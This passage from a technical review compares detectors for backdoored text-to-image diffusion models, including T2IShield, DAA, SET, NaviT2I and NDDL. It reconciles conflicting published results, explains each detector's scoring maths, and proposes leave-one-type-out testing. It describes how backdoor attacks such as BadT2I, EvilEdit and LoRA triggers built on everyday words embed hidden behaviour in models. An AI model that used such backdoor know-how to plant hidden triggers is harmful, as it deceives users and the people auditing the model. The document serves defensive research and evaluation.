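The distinction between a bad threshold and a bad warning sign is sound, but the two papers differ on which results reflect which problem. All figures below are AUROC on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Detector and attack | Tests in the DAA paper | Tests in the SET paper |
|---|---:|---:|
| FTT on IBA | 94.12% | 40.9% |
| CDA on IBA | 81.46% | 5.5% |
| CDA on BadT2I | 50.27% | 99.8% |
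| DAA-S on BadT2I | 61.26% | 97.3% |
| UFID on Rickrolling | 98.32% | 37.4% |

In the SET tests, FTT's warning sign failed on IBA and CDA's worked almost perfectly on BadT2I. The DAA results were the reverse, and a difference in thresholds can't explain the disagreement.

The two teams probably tested different types of BadT2I backdoor. Wang and colleagues used object swaps, such as tiger to zebra. Li and colleagues inserted the trigger into random photo captions and described BadT2I as an attack that isn't tied to particular text. A backdoor that turns tigers into zebras would have no effect on most captions because they don't mention tigers, so Li and colleagues more likely used a patch or style backdoor.

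The clean prompts may explain part of the disagreement on IBA. Wang and colleagues make clean prompts by deleting the trigger, but IBA's trigger is a sentence structure, which can't be deleted. In their published example, the clean version rearranges the sentence instead. One of their IBA triggers is a long string of nouns separated by commas. If its clean counterparts were ordinary sentences, FTT could have been responding to the unusual grammar rather than to the backdoor.

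The choice of clean prompts also affects SET's tests on EvilEdit. All the triggered prompts mention a cat, while the clean ones are random captions. A detector could gain or lose accuracy because of how it handles prompts about cats in general. DAA's matched prompts mostly avoid this problem.

### T2IShield on BadT2I: 85% or close to useless?

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, which presents the NDDL detector, reports a third, different set of results. In its tests, T2IShield had an accuracy of 84.8% and an AUROC of 84.6% on BadT2I.

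| Tests from | Base model | BadT2I trigger | BadT2I target | T2IShield result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Zero-width space | Object swaps | AUROC 59.9% (FTT), 50.3% (CDA) |
| BlackMirror | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Zero-width space | Object, patch and style | F1 44%, 22% and 6% |
| SET | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Not stated | Not stated | AUROC 72.3% (FTT), 99.8% (CDA) |
| NDDL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Zero-width space and "I like this photo." | Not stated | Accuracy 84.8%, AUROC 84.6% |

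The base model is an unlikely explanation. BlackMirror and NDDL both used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and T2IShield's accuracy in the NDDL tests was almost the same (84.3%) on the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

A different threshold can't reconcile NDDL's results with DAA's either. If a threshold catches a share t of triggered prompts and passes a share c of clean ones, AUROC is at least t × c, so accuracy on a test with equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts can't exceed (1 + AUROC) ÷ 2. DAA's AUROC figures limit accuracy to 79.9% for FTT and 75.1% for CDA, both below NDDL's 84.8%. In the BlackMirror tests, T2IShield wrongly flagged 27% to 36% of clean prompts on the three BadT2I backdoors, so its threshold wasn't simply too strict.

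The trigger might explain some of the difference. The NDDL paper used both the invisible character and a visible sentence but gives one detection score for BadT2I. A sentence adds several tokens, which could disturb the attention maps more. But if the score is a simple average, a perfect AUROC on the sentence would raise DAA's FTT figure only to (59.86 + 100) ÷ 2 = 79.9%, short of 84.6%. The sentence could explain the whole gap only if it counted for more than half of the score, or if the invisible character was easier to detect than in DAA's tests.

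The filter in the DAA tests should have left easier cases and so raised T2IShield's score, yet T2IShield scored lower there than in NDDL's tests. BlackMirror labelled failed triggers as benign, which could have raised T2IShield's false-positive rate but can't explain why it caught only 1 of 25 successful style triggers.

A difference in the backdoor's target is a more likely explanation for the conflict with DAA, which tested only object swaps. The NDDL paper took its prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of user-written prompts, and may have tested a patch or style backdoor. But BlackMirror tested both and found T2IShield even weaker on them than on the object backdoor.

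That leaves differences in how the teams ran T2IShield and chose their prompts. NDDL and BlackMirror each give a single T2IShield score without separating FTT from CDA, and in the SET tests the two methods were 27 points apart on BadT2I. A version of CDA retrained on BadT2I would also have a large advantage over the published one. Prompt length may matter too. User-written prompts are often longer than the captions in the BlackMirror tests, and Wang and colleagues found that DAA detected Rickrolling more easily in longer prompts.

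The NDDL results for T2IShield are unusual on other attacks as well. Its AUROC was between 81.9% and 86.1% on BadT2I, EvilEdit, Rickrolling and MasqLoRA, although these attacks work very differently. T2IShield scored above 99% on Rickrolling in both the DAA and SET tests. Retraining T2IShield on a mixture of attacks might explain why the NDDL results are so even, but this is a guess.

None of these explanations settles the conflict, so relying on either the 84.8% or the near-chance results would be unwise until someone runs both T2IShield tests on BadT2I's object, patch and style versions with the same prompts.

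The results on EvilEdit are more consistent. T2IShield's two tests had AUROCs of 57.1% and 64.5% in the DAA paper, and 36.3% and 45.0% in the SET paper. Its F1 score was 42.9% in the BlackMirror tests and 36.0% in those by Xu and colleagues, who designed GrainPS. Only NDDL reported a good result, an AUROC of 85.8%. The evidence that T2IShield is weak on at least one object backdoor therefore doesn't depend on the disputed BadT2I figures.

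### What an average hides

A detector's average score depends on which attacks the researchers included. In the DAA tests, FTT's average F1 score was 41.5% over five attacks. With the same detector and prompts, the average would have been 61.6% over only Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit, and 10.2% over only EvilEdit, IBA and BadT2I.

Two papers can also report similar averages but disagree on individual attacks. DAA-S had an average AUROC of 87.7% in its designers' tests and 86.0% in SET's, over the same five named attacks. But the results differed by 36 points on BadT2I, 19 on IBA and 17 on VillanDiffusion. The averages were close because some of the differences were in opposite directions and largely cancelled out.

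The SET results also show roughly how much knowing the attack helps. Of the six detectors compared with SET, DAA-S had the best average AUROC, 86.0%. Someone who knew the attack in advance could choose the best of the six for each attack, such as UFID for VillanDiffusion and DAA-I for EvilEdit, and average 91.4%. The 5.4-point gain comes only from the choice of detector, without any retuning. It is slightly overestimated because the best detectors were picked after seeing the results.

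Someone who doesn't know the attack should look at the lowest score instead. In the SET tests, DAA-S and NaviT2I had similar average AUROCs, 86.0% and 85.0%, but their lowest scores were 76.6% and 54.9%. DAA-S therefore looks safer by AUROC, but with the thresholds used in those tests, both detectors were right only about half the time on IBA.

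## Use detectors that learn only from clean prompts

Three white-box detectors, NaviT2I, SET and NDDL, learn only from clean prompts, which are easy to collect. Each one runs the suspect model on these prompts, records how the model's internal signals behave, and flags later prompts whose signals fall outside the normal range.

T2IShield works only if its designers correctly predicted what a backdoor does to the attention maps. A detector that learns from clean prompts alone requires only that the backdoor do something unusual. Its designers still have to choose what to measure, and the detector will miss any trigger that leaves that measurement in the normal range.

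### NaviT2I: a word with too much influence

Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, looked for words that affect a model's internal activity far more than their meaning would justify. NaviT2I works as follows:

1. Skip very common words such as "a" and "on". Replace each remaining token in turn with a blank padding token.
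2. Run the original prompt and each altered prompt through the first denoising step, starting from the same noise, and record the output of every layer in the U-Net.
3. For each altered prompt, calculate the average difference from the original in each layer and add up the layers.
4. Divide this total by the distance between the text vectors of the two prompts.
5. Compare the most influential token with the ordinary ones, and flag the prompt if the ratio is above a threshold.

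In symbols, the influence of token k is

Vₖ = δ(c, cₖ) / ‖T(c) − T(cₖ)‖

where c is the prompt, cₖ is the prompt without token k, δ is the total change in activity and T is the text encoder. The division corrects for meaning. Removing "dog" from a prompt should change the picture more than removing "brown", so a large change in activity is suspicious only if the change in meaning is small.

The prompt's score is S = max(V) / mean(V′), where V′ leaves out the top quarter of the values so that a trigger doesn't raise the average it is compared with. Suppose five words have influences of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. The average of the lowest three is 1.0, so the score is 1.4. If the last word is instead a trigger with an influence of 3.6, the score is 3.6.

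Zhai and colleagues set the threshold by fitting a bell curve to the scores of clean prompts. The threshold is τ = μ + mσ, where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and m is 1.2. If clean prompts have a mean score of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 1.96, so the detector accepts the clean prompt above and rejects the triggered one.

The choice of m largely decides the false-positive rate. If the scores really follow a bell curve, the rates are:

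| m | Clean prompts wrongly flagged | False alarms per 10,000 clean prompts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 | 11.5% | 1,151 |
| 1.64 | 5.1% | 505 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 228 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 13 |

So NaviT2I should wrongly flag about one clean prompt in nine at its published setting. That setting suits a test in which half the prompts contain a trigger. Someone who expects few triggers would probably want a larger m, even though it would miss more of them.

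NaviT2I uses only the first step because the prompt influences the image most in the early steps. When Zhai and colleagues switched prompts partway through generation, the image followed the prompt from the early steps, even if they used the other prompt for longer. They also prove that, in a well-trained model, the difference between the noise estimates for two prompts shrinks exponentially as the noise falls. The proof applies to all prompts, so it supports measuring early but doesn't show that triggers will stand out. Stopping early also saves time. A typical caption has about six words to test, so it needs seven passes through the U-Net instead of 50 and takes 1.24 seconds on their graphics card.

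### NaviT2I's results by type

Zhai and colleagues tested NaviT2I on eight backdoors, with 500 triggered and 500 clean prompts for each.

| Attack | Type | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Whole image | 99.9% | 91.2% |
| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | Whole image | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| VillanDiffusion, two-token trigger | Whole image | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Personalization | Object | 99.8% | 95.6% |
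| EvilEdit | Object | 85.5% | 71.7% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | Patch | 89.7% | 79.2% |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | Style | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| Average | | 96.3% | 89.3% |

NaviT2I did well on at least one backdoor of every type, so its measurement is much more general than T2IShield's. Its results varied more within types than between them. For example, its AUROC differed by 14 points between the two object attacks, EvilEdit and Personalization. Both scores may be slightly inflated, because Zhai and colleagues kept only the triggered prompts that worked for these attacks.

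The two patch backdoors differ mainly in their triggers, and NaviT2I did worse on the one triggered by a sentence. This may be partly due to its scoring rule. If a short caption such as "a dog on a couch" follows "I like this photo.", about half of the words that NaviT2I tests belong to the trigger. Some trigger words therefore stay in the average even after NaviT2I leaves out the top quarter, which lowers the score.

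### SET: turning attention up and down

NaviT2I removes words, whereas SET keeps the prompt as it is and changes the strength of the model's attention. Li and colleagues, who designed SET, multiply the cross-attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax function converts them into weights:

R^λ = softmax(λS)V

Here S is the scores, V is the value vectors and R is the layer's output. The model works normally when λ is 1. A smaller λ spreads attention more evenly over the words, and a larger one concentrates it on the word with the highest score. For example, if two words score 1 and 0 for a region, their normal weights are 73% and 27%. The weights become 55% and 45% when λ is 0.2, and 99.9% and 0.1% when λ is 7.

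SET uses five values of λ (0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20) over the first five denoising steps. For each value, step and selected layer, it calculates the mean squared difference between the altered output and the normal one. It also scales self-attention, which lets regions of the image influence one another, so that the disturbance spreads further. The resulting list of differences describes how the model responds to the prompt when its attention is scaled.

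A small neural network, g, then compresses each list into a point. SET finds the centre c of the points for 1,000 clean prompts, after discarding the most distant few, and trains the network to fit most of them inside a small sphere. This is a one-class objective, because all the training examples belong to one class, clean prompts:

minimise R² + (1/(νN)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖g(fᵢ) − c‖² − R²)

In this formula, R is the radius of the sphere, N is the number of clean prompts, fᵢ is the standardised list for prompt i, and ν is the share of clean prompts that may fall outside. The first term makes the sphere smaller, and the second adds a penalty for every clean prompt left outside it. SET flags a new prompt if its point lies outside the sphere.

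Because SET uses distance from a centre, it can flag departures in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that triggered prompts can react more strongly than clean ones under one attack and less strongly under another. A rule that flags only strong reactions would therefore rank prompts in the wrong order for some backdoors, as CDA did on IBA.

The test results are better evidence than Li and colleagues' theorem. According to the theorem, when λ is close to 1, the average reaction of each class grows in proportion to (λ − 1)², so clean and triggered prompts separate if the two constants of proportionality differ. But the theorem assumes that they differ, and it covers averages rather than individual prompts. It also applies only near λ = 1, while SET uses values from 0.2 to 20.

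| Attack | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 83.4% | 65.1% |
| IBA | 92.9% | 64.9% |
| Average | 95.1% | 84.8% |

The abstract's gains of 9.1% in AUROC and 6.5% in accuracy are percentage points over DAA-S, the next best detector on average.

The low accuracy on IBA reflects a badly placed boundary. If SET wrongly flagged 10% of clean prompts there, it caught only about 40% of the triggered ones. The sphere is fitted only to clean prompts, so training gives no information about how close to its edge the triggered prompts will fall.

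### NDDL: predicting the next denoising step

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* takes a third approach, learning how a clean generation normally moves from one step to the next. At each step, its method, NDDL, summarises the cross-attention weights, the noisy grid and the predicted noise in a vector rₜ. The numbers in rₜ include how widely attention spreads over the words and how much of the grid's energy is in fine detail.

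A neural network, G, learns from clean prompts to predict the change in this vector:

r̂ₜ₊₁ = rₜ + G(rₜ, t)

The network also receives the step number t because normal changes vary by stage. For a new prompt, NDDL measures the error at each step as Eₜ = ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖² / d, where d is the length of the vector. It divides the chosen part of the process into short windows, averages the errors in each, and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. The threshold is the mean clean score plus m standard deviations, as in NaviT2I.

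Suppose, with invented numbers, that clean prompts have a mean score of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.004. If m is 2, the threshold is 0.020 + 2 × 0.004 = 0.028. A new prompt has average errors of 0.018, 0.035 and 0.021 in three windows. Its score is the largest of these, 0.035, so NDDL flags it. The average over the three windows is 0.025, which would have passed. Using the worst window lets NDDL catch a disturbance that lasts only a few steps.

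The NDDL paper tests five attacks on two versions of Stable Diffusion, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack.

| Attack | Accuracy, version 1.5 | AUROC, version 1.5 | Accuracy, XL | AUROC, XL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadT2I | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| EvilEdit | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| MasqLoRA | 98.2% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Rickrolling | 98.2% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
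| STEBA | 96.8% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 97.0% |

These are the best results any of the three detectors has in its own paper, especially on EvilEdit, where the other two performed poorly. NDDL also reached 91.2% accuracy and 92.7% AUROC on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. This shows that the method can work on a different architecture, but the test used only Rickrolling, so it doesn't show whether NDDL can detect other backdoors there.

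NDDL's reported accuracy and AUROC are unusually close. On Rickrolling they are 98.2% and 98.1%, and they are nearly equal for every other attack. AUROC is normally well above accuracy when a detector makes ordinary errors. If clean and triggered scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 98.1% would allow at most about 93% accuracy. The reported figures are possible if most triggered prompts are very easy to detect and a few look completely normal, but this would be worth checking in a repeat of the test.

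### When NDDL's separation is guaranteed

The NDDL paper proves two bounds that show when the method is guaranteed to work. Let η be the predictor's largest error on normal behaviour at a given step, and let δ be the extra change the backdoor causes.

For a clean prompt, the prediction error is at most η. For a triggered prompt, the error combines the backdoor's change with the predictor's own mistake. In the worst case the mistake partly cancels the change, so the error is at least ‖δ‖ − η. Every triggered prompt is therefore sure to have a larger error than every clean one if

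‖δ‖ − η > η, or ‖δ‖ > 2η.

If η is 0.10 and the backdoor's change is 0.25, a clean error can't exceed 0.10 and a triggered error can't be less than 0.15. If the change is only 0.15, the triggered error could be as low as 0.05, and the two groups could overlap. They might still separate in practice, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Averaging over a window makes the guarantee's condition harder to meet. Suppose η is the same at every step, windows are five steps long, and the backdoor disturbs only one step. In the worst case, the other four errors are zero, so the window's average squared error is (‖δ‖ − η)² / 5. For this to exceed the largest possible clean average, η², ‖δ‖ must be more than (1 + √5)η, or about 3.2η.

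A user can estimate η on clean prompts but cannot know δ without a triggered prompt. The proof also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about normal behaviour in the states a triggered prompt passes through. This may not hold, because the network was not trained on such states. An error there could make a triggered prompt easier or harder to detect.

### What the designers still knew about the attacks

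None of these detectors learns its boundary from triggered prompts, but their designers used triggered prompts to decide what to measure. The NDDL paper compares clean and triggered generations for all five of its test attacks before introducing the detector. Li and colleagues show the signal behind SET on four of their five test attacks. Zhai and Li's team identified NaviT2I's signal on Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and EvilEdit, all of which also appear in their results table.

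Known attacks also influenced the settings. The NDDL paper compares three stages of denoising on BadT2I and finds that steps 16 to 30 work best. It also uses BadT2I for other comparisons, including one in which accuracy was 63.5% with attention measurements alone and 99.0% with all three kinds of measurement. This tuning probably explains little of NDDL's success elsewhere, because its accuracy on the other four attacks still averaged 97.9%. Those four attacks are a reasonable test of the settings if the designers fixed the settings before testing on them.

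SET depends much more on its settings. Li and colleagues changed one at a time and measured the average results.

| Change to SET | Average AUROC |
|---|---:|
| None | 95.1% |
| 800 clean prompts instead of 1,000 | 61.8% |
| 1,200 clean prompts | 44.5% |
| 1,500 clean prompts | 70.1% |
| No scaling of self-attention | 33.8% |
| Only values of λ above 1 | 77.6% |
| First denoising step only | 14.3% |
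| First seven steps instead of five | 68.3% |

Li and colleagues suggest that extra clean prompts can widen the normal region by adding variety. That might explain a small loss, but probably not a 51-point drop in average AUROC after adding 200 prompts, followed by a 26-point rise after adding another 300. Training may instead be unstable. Either way, someone with only clean prompts couldn't tell a version of the detector that scores 95% from one that scores 45%, because both would fit those prompts.

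The best time to measure also differs among the three detectors. NaviT2I does best at the first step, SET needs the first five, and NDDL does worst in the early steps. The best time presumably depends on the signal each detector measures, so users have no general rule for an unfamiliar backdoor.

NaviT2I also assumes that common words aren't triggers, so it skips them. Zhai and Li's team reason that such words appear too often in ordinary text to be useful to an attacker. That is sensible for a single word, but an attacker could try an unusual sequence of common words.

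### An outside test of NaviT2I and SET

Liu and Zhang tested both detectors on 15 backdoor settings. They set the thresholds separately for each model, using the same 1,000 clean prompts. Although they had designed a competing detector, their test is more informative than another test by the designers of the two detectors.

Some settings use attack methods from each detector's own paper, and others don't. Comparing the averages of the two groups gives a rough measure of how much familiarity with an attack helps.

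| Detector | Attack methods | Settings | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NaviT2I | In its own tests | 8 | 94.0% | 82.7% | 10.4% |
| NaviT2I | Others | 7 | 78.7% | 51.4% | 10.2% |
| SET | In its own tests | 8 | 86.7% | 68.7% | 8.8% |
| SET | Others | 7 | 71.3% | 33.4% | 8.0% |

Both detectors lost about 15 points of AUROC on attacks their designers hadn't used, and SET's recall fell by half. The unfamiliar attacks may be harder. Four of each detector's seven unfamiliar attacks are also LoRA attacks, for which Liu and Zhang used slightly different clean prompts. Without those four, both detectors averaged about 80% on unfamiliar attacks, so NaviT2I still lost 14 points and SET lost 7.

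The false-positive rates hardly changed. For NaviT2I, they stayed between 7.6% and 12.0% in all 15 settings, close to the 11.5% expected from a normal distribution. Recall ranged from 4.2% to 100%. Learning from clean prompts can therefore control a detector's false-positive rate, but it can't ensure that the detector detects any attacks.

Unfamiliar triggers seem to weaken detection as much as unfamiliar attacks do. SET caught every triggered prompt when BadT2I used its one-token trigger, but only 15.6% when it used a sentence. On IBA, SET caught 65.8% of triggered prompts and NaviT2I caught 37.8%, which supports the claim by SET's designers that it handles hidden triggers better.

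Liu and Zhang's own method, TS-I, did best, with an average AUROC of 99.3%, recall of 95.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. It subtracts the weights of a clean base model from those of the suspect model and measures how strongly each word in the prompt responds to the difference. The threshold is set so that 95% of clean prompts score below it. TS-I needs a trustworthy copy of the exact model the attacker started from. Someone checking a LoRA made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 will usually have one, but someone with a model of unknown origin may not.

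### When a clean prompt contains the trigger

A set of prompts is clean only if none of them activates the backdoor, and someone who doesn't know the trigger can't guarantee this. The risk is small when the trigger is an invisible character, but much larger when the attacker chooses ordinary words so that users will activate the backdoor without meaning to.

Several attacks use everyday words as triggers. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes backdoors that steer images towards McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola when a prompt contains "burger", "coffee" or "drink". In *Customization under Fire* (2026), a LoRA backdoor promotes Nike when the prompt mentions "sportswear". Naseh and colleagues choose word pairs such as "boy" and "eating" because people commonly use them.

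If a trigger word appears in one prompt in 200, a random set of 1,000 prompts will contain about five triggered prompts, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1%. Even if the trigger is a pair of words that appears in only one prompt in 10,000, the set has about a 10% chance of containing it.

A backdoor can also respond to only part of its trigger. In an early version of BadT2I with the trigger "I love diffusion", Zhai and colleagues found that some harmless prompts containing only part of the phrase produced the patch. They fixed this by adding partial phrases to the training data. In the NaviT2I tests, the BadT2I backdoor with the trigger "I like this photo." activated on 7% of harmless prompts.

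How much contamination affects a threshold depends on how the detector sets it. In the NaviT2I example, clean scores have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If 7% of the supposedly clean prompts activate the backdoor and score around 3.6, the mean rises to 1.74 and the standard deviation to 0.59. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.45, which is still low enough to catch most triggered prompts. But a threshold at the 95th percentile would fall among the triggered scores and miss about two in seven triggered prompts. With only 1% contamination, the 95th percentile would barely move.

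SET and NDDL face an additional problem because they also train on the clean prompts. If some of those prompts contain the trigger, the detectors could learn the backdoor's behaviour as normal. A handful of triggered prompts would probably have little effect on SET, since it discards the most distant points when it finds the centre and allows some prompts to fall outside the sphere. GrainPS avoids the problem by taking its threshold from an ordinary pre-trained model, though that threshold may not suit the suspect model as well.

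A partial remedy is to look at the pictures from the highest-scoring clean prompts before using them. This would reveal a cat where the prompt asked for a dog, but it might miss a branded coffee cup that fits its prompt.

### Harmless prompts that look abnormal

Many LoRA files have an activation word that their makers advertise, and using it changes the model's behaviour a great deal. A detector calibrated on prompts without this word could falsely flag everyone who uses the file as intended.

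Liu and Zhang therefore included the activation word in the clean prompts for each LoRA. This kept false alarms low but made triggers harder to detect, because the harmless word also produced a strong response. TS-I caught 69.0% of triggered prompts for MasqLoRA's object backdoor and 75.6% for its style backdoor, compared with at least 94% in every other setting. NaviT2I caught only 4.2% on the attack from *Customization under Fire* that uses common words as triggers, with an AUROC of 50.0%. The activation word may partly explain this result too, since NaviT2I compares words within a prompt and a clean prompt already contained one with an unusually large effect.

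Differences in how people write prompts can also cause false alarms. Most published tests calibrate on short photo captions from MSCOCO, but users often write longer prompts that list artists, camera settings and styles. The highest of ten values tends to be further above the average than the highest of six, so a harmless long prompt will probably get a higher NaviT2I score than a harmless short one.

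The NaviT2I paper also tests its threshold on longer captions from Flickr, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4. Accuracy on Rickrolling's style backdoor fell from 91.8% to 83.3%, although AUROC was still 99.6%. The detector's scores separated backdoored prompts from clean ones as well as before, but the threshold no longer fitted. If all the errors were false alarms, the detector flagged about a third of the clean captions.

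Calibrating on prompts like the user's own is therefore better than using a standard downloaded set. NDDL's tests come closest to this because they use prompts from real users. However, more varied prompts widen the normal range, so a prompt containing a trigger is more likely to fall within it.

It also helps to keep some clean prompts out of the calibration and use them to measure the false-positive rate. If a detector flags 50 of 1,000 held-out prompts, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 6.5%. Even if it flags none, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 30 false alarms in 10,000 prompts.

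## Test a detector on a type it has not seen

Clean prompts are enough to measure a detector's false-positive rate on a downloaded model, but not its recall. Measuring recall requires triggered prompts, and to get them a tester usually has to plant backdoors in spare copies of a model. The value of the result depends largely on which backdoors the tester chooses, because a good score on types the detector's designers worked with mostly confirms what they already knew.

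### Audit five places where attack knowledge can enter

Knowledge of particular attacks can influence a detector's warning sign, training samples, thresholds, settings and list of backdoor types, as well as how the test data is chosen or filtered.

| Detector | Warning sign | Training samples | Threshold and settings | List of types | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Suits whole-image backdoors | Triggered prompts from two attacks, for CDA only | FTT threshold from the same two attacks | None | The same two attacks, both whole-image |
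| UFID | Suits whole-image backdoors | None | Threshold from clean prompts | None | BadT2I only in the extended version |
| GrainPS | Suits whole-image and object backdoors | None | Threshold from clean captions | Object words only | No patch or style backdoors |
| DAA | First seen on Rickrolling | None | Time window and threshold from all the test attacks | None | No failed triggers, no patch or style backdoors |
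| BlackMirror | Needs a picture that contradicts the prompt | None | Threshold and number of pictures from the test attacks | Objects, patches and six styles | Failed triggers count as clean |
| NaviT2I | First seen on four of the test attacks | None | Threshold from clean prompts | None, but it skips common words | No failed triggers for two attacks |
| SET | First seen on four of the five test attacks | Clean prompts | Settings compared on the test attacks | None | For EvilEdit, triggered prompts all mention cats and clean ones are random |
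| NDDL | Compared on all five test attacks | Clean prompts | Denoising steps from BadT2I | None | BadT2I's target not stated |

All eight detectors in the table rely on some knowledge of attacks, since nobody can design a detector without looking at a few backdoors. The table is therefore more useful for deciding what to test next than as a reason to reject them all. DAA needs a test on patch and style backdoors, and BlackMirror needs one on a style outside its six. A good test for SET and NDDL would use an attack that appeared after the detector did.

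A tester can report separate flag rates for clean prompts, triggers that worked and triggers that failed, rather than removing failed triggers or counting them as clean.

### Withhold one type at a time

In a leave-one-type-out test, the tester makes every decision about the detector before it meets the type used for scoring. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a type to withhold, and remove every backdoor of that type from the tuning data.
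2. Remove any other backdoor that shares a trigger or an injection method with the withheld ones.
3. Fix the code, the settings and the rule for calculating the threshold.
4. Apply that rule to clean prompts from the withheld model. A user could do this too, so it doesn't give the detector an unfair advantage.
5. Score triggered prompts and a separate set of clean prompts on the withheld model.
6. Run the triggered prompts through an untouched copy of the model as well.
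7. Repeat for each of the other types, then do the same for trigger forms and places of injection.

The second step can remove whole attacks from the tuning set. BadT2I and Rickrolling each use the same trigger for several types, so a tester who wants to withhold style properly would have to drop both and tune on VillanDiffusion, EvilEdit, Personalization and IBA. Patches are even harder to test because BadT2I is the only patch attack in most of these tests. A poor result on it could be due to the patch, the trigger or the poisoned training data, and testers could tell which only by adding a second patch attack made in another way.

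The sixth step is to check whether the detector responds to the backdoor or just to odd wording. If it flags the same prompts on an untouched model, the wording is probably responsible. False alarms on an untouched model can be common. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports rates of 5.4% for CDA, 9.8% for NaviT2I, 11.4% for FTT and 18.7% for UFID.

None of the papers that introduced the eight detectors reports this test in full, though someone may have run it elsewhere. The T2IShield appendix reports tuning on one attack and testing on another, but both attacks replace the whole image. When Wang and colleagues tuned DAA on one attack at a time, they reported only AUROC, which doesn't measure how well a chosen threshold works. Liu and Zhang tested GrainPS and NaviT2I on some attack methods that neither detector's designers had used, but they didn't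 withhold each type in turn.

The DAA results do allow a small version of the test for one setting, the measure DAA-S uses to compare two attention maps. Wang and colleagues tried three measures and kept the Frobenius norm, which had the highest average AUROC over the five attacks, 87.67%. SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity between pictures, came second with 86.45%. The table shows what would have happened if they had chosen the measure without seeing one of the two types.

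| Withheld type | Frobenius norm on the other type | SSIM on the other type | Choice | Result on the withheld type | Result with the better measure |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Whole image (Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, IBA) | 70.7% | 78.4% | SSIM | 91.8% | 98.9% |
| Object (EvilEdit, BadT2I) | 98.9% | 91.8% | Frobenius norm | 70.7% | 78.4% |

Both times, the measure that does better on the available attacks is the worse one for the withheld type. Not knowing the type when choosing this one DAA-S setting lowers AUROC by between seven and eight points. Wang and colleagues chose another setting, the time window, using tuning data that included all five attacks, so a full test could easily show a larger drop.

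### Report the worst group at a fixed false-positive rate

An average can hide a group of backdoors that a detector almost never catches. Liu and Zhang's tests of LoRA files show this for backdoors injected in different places. They planted backdoors in 840 LoRAs, 120 for each of seven attack settings, and gave GrainPS and NaviT2I one triggered prompt per file. Their own TokenScanner had no triggered prompts and instead measured how strongly each file responded to every token in the text encoder's vocabulary. The figures below are the share of backdoored files that each method caught.

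| Part of the model that the LoRA changes | GrainPS | NaviT2I | TokenScanner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text encoder and U-Net | 90.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| U-Net only | 30.6% | 44.4% | 91.9% |
| Text encoder only | 73.8% | 90.8% | 100% |
| All | 59.9% | 73.1% | 96.6% |

NaviT2I detected 73.1% of backdoors overall but less than half of those in the U-Net. Among the U-Net backdoors, it detected 90% of those from VillanDiffusion but only 2 of the 120 triggered by common keywords. The weakness therefore seems to come more from the form of the trigger than from where the backdoor was injected, but a tester would need to vary the two separately to be sure.

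These recall figures also come with different false-positive rates: 18.5% for GrainPS, 26.1% for NaviT2I and 11.0% for TokenScanner. Allowing more false alarms can usually raise a detector's recall, so comparing recall alone can be misleading. When Liu and Zhang made TokenScanner's threshold stricter, its false-positive rate fell from 11.0% to 5.2% and its recall from 96.6% to 84.3%.

It is better to pick a false-positive rate, such as 1% or 5%, before the test and report every detector's recall at that rate. The threshold for that rate should come from clean prompts, as in the fourth step above.

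### Correct for how rare triggers are

The half-and-half split in most detector tests inflates precision, as explained earlier. If π is the share of prompts that contain a trigger, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With BlackMirror's average recall of 95.42% and false-positive rate of 15.09%, a million prompts would give the following results.

| Triggered prompts in a million | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
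|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500,000 | 477,100 | 75,450 | 86.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,542 | 149,391 | 6.0% |
| 100 | 95 | 150,885 | 0.06% |

Checking every flag in the last row at one minute each would take about 2,500 hours and find 95 triggers. Nobody has measured how often triggers turn up in real use, so 100 in a million is only an example. The true share could be much higher if the trigger is an everyday word, and it is zero for a clean model.

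If 100 prompts in a million contain a trigger, a detector with BlackMirror's recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in roughly 10,500 clean prompts, for half of its flags to be correct. None of the detectors discussed here has shown a rate near that in a test with enough prompts to measure it.

This makes automatic blocking impractical for most users, but a flag can still justify a closer look. A detector that names a suspicious word helps, because the user can try the word in a few harmless prompts and look at the pictures. In Liu and Zhang's tests, a trigger token was among TokenScanner's top five candidates for 99.4% of the backdoored LoRAs. The figure was 98.3% for the VillanDiffusion files, although TokenScanner flagged only 80% of them.

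### Check the number of prompts and backdoors

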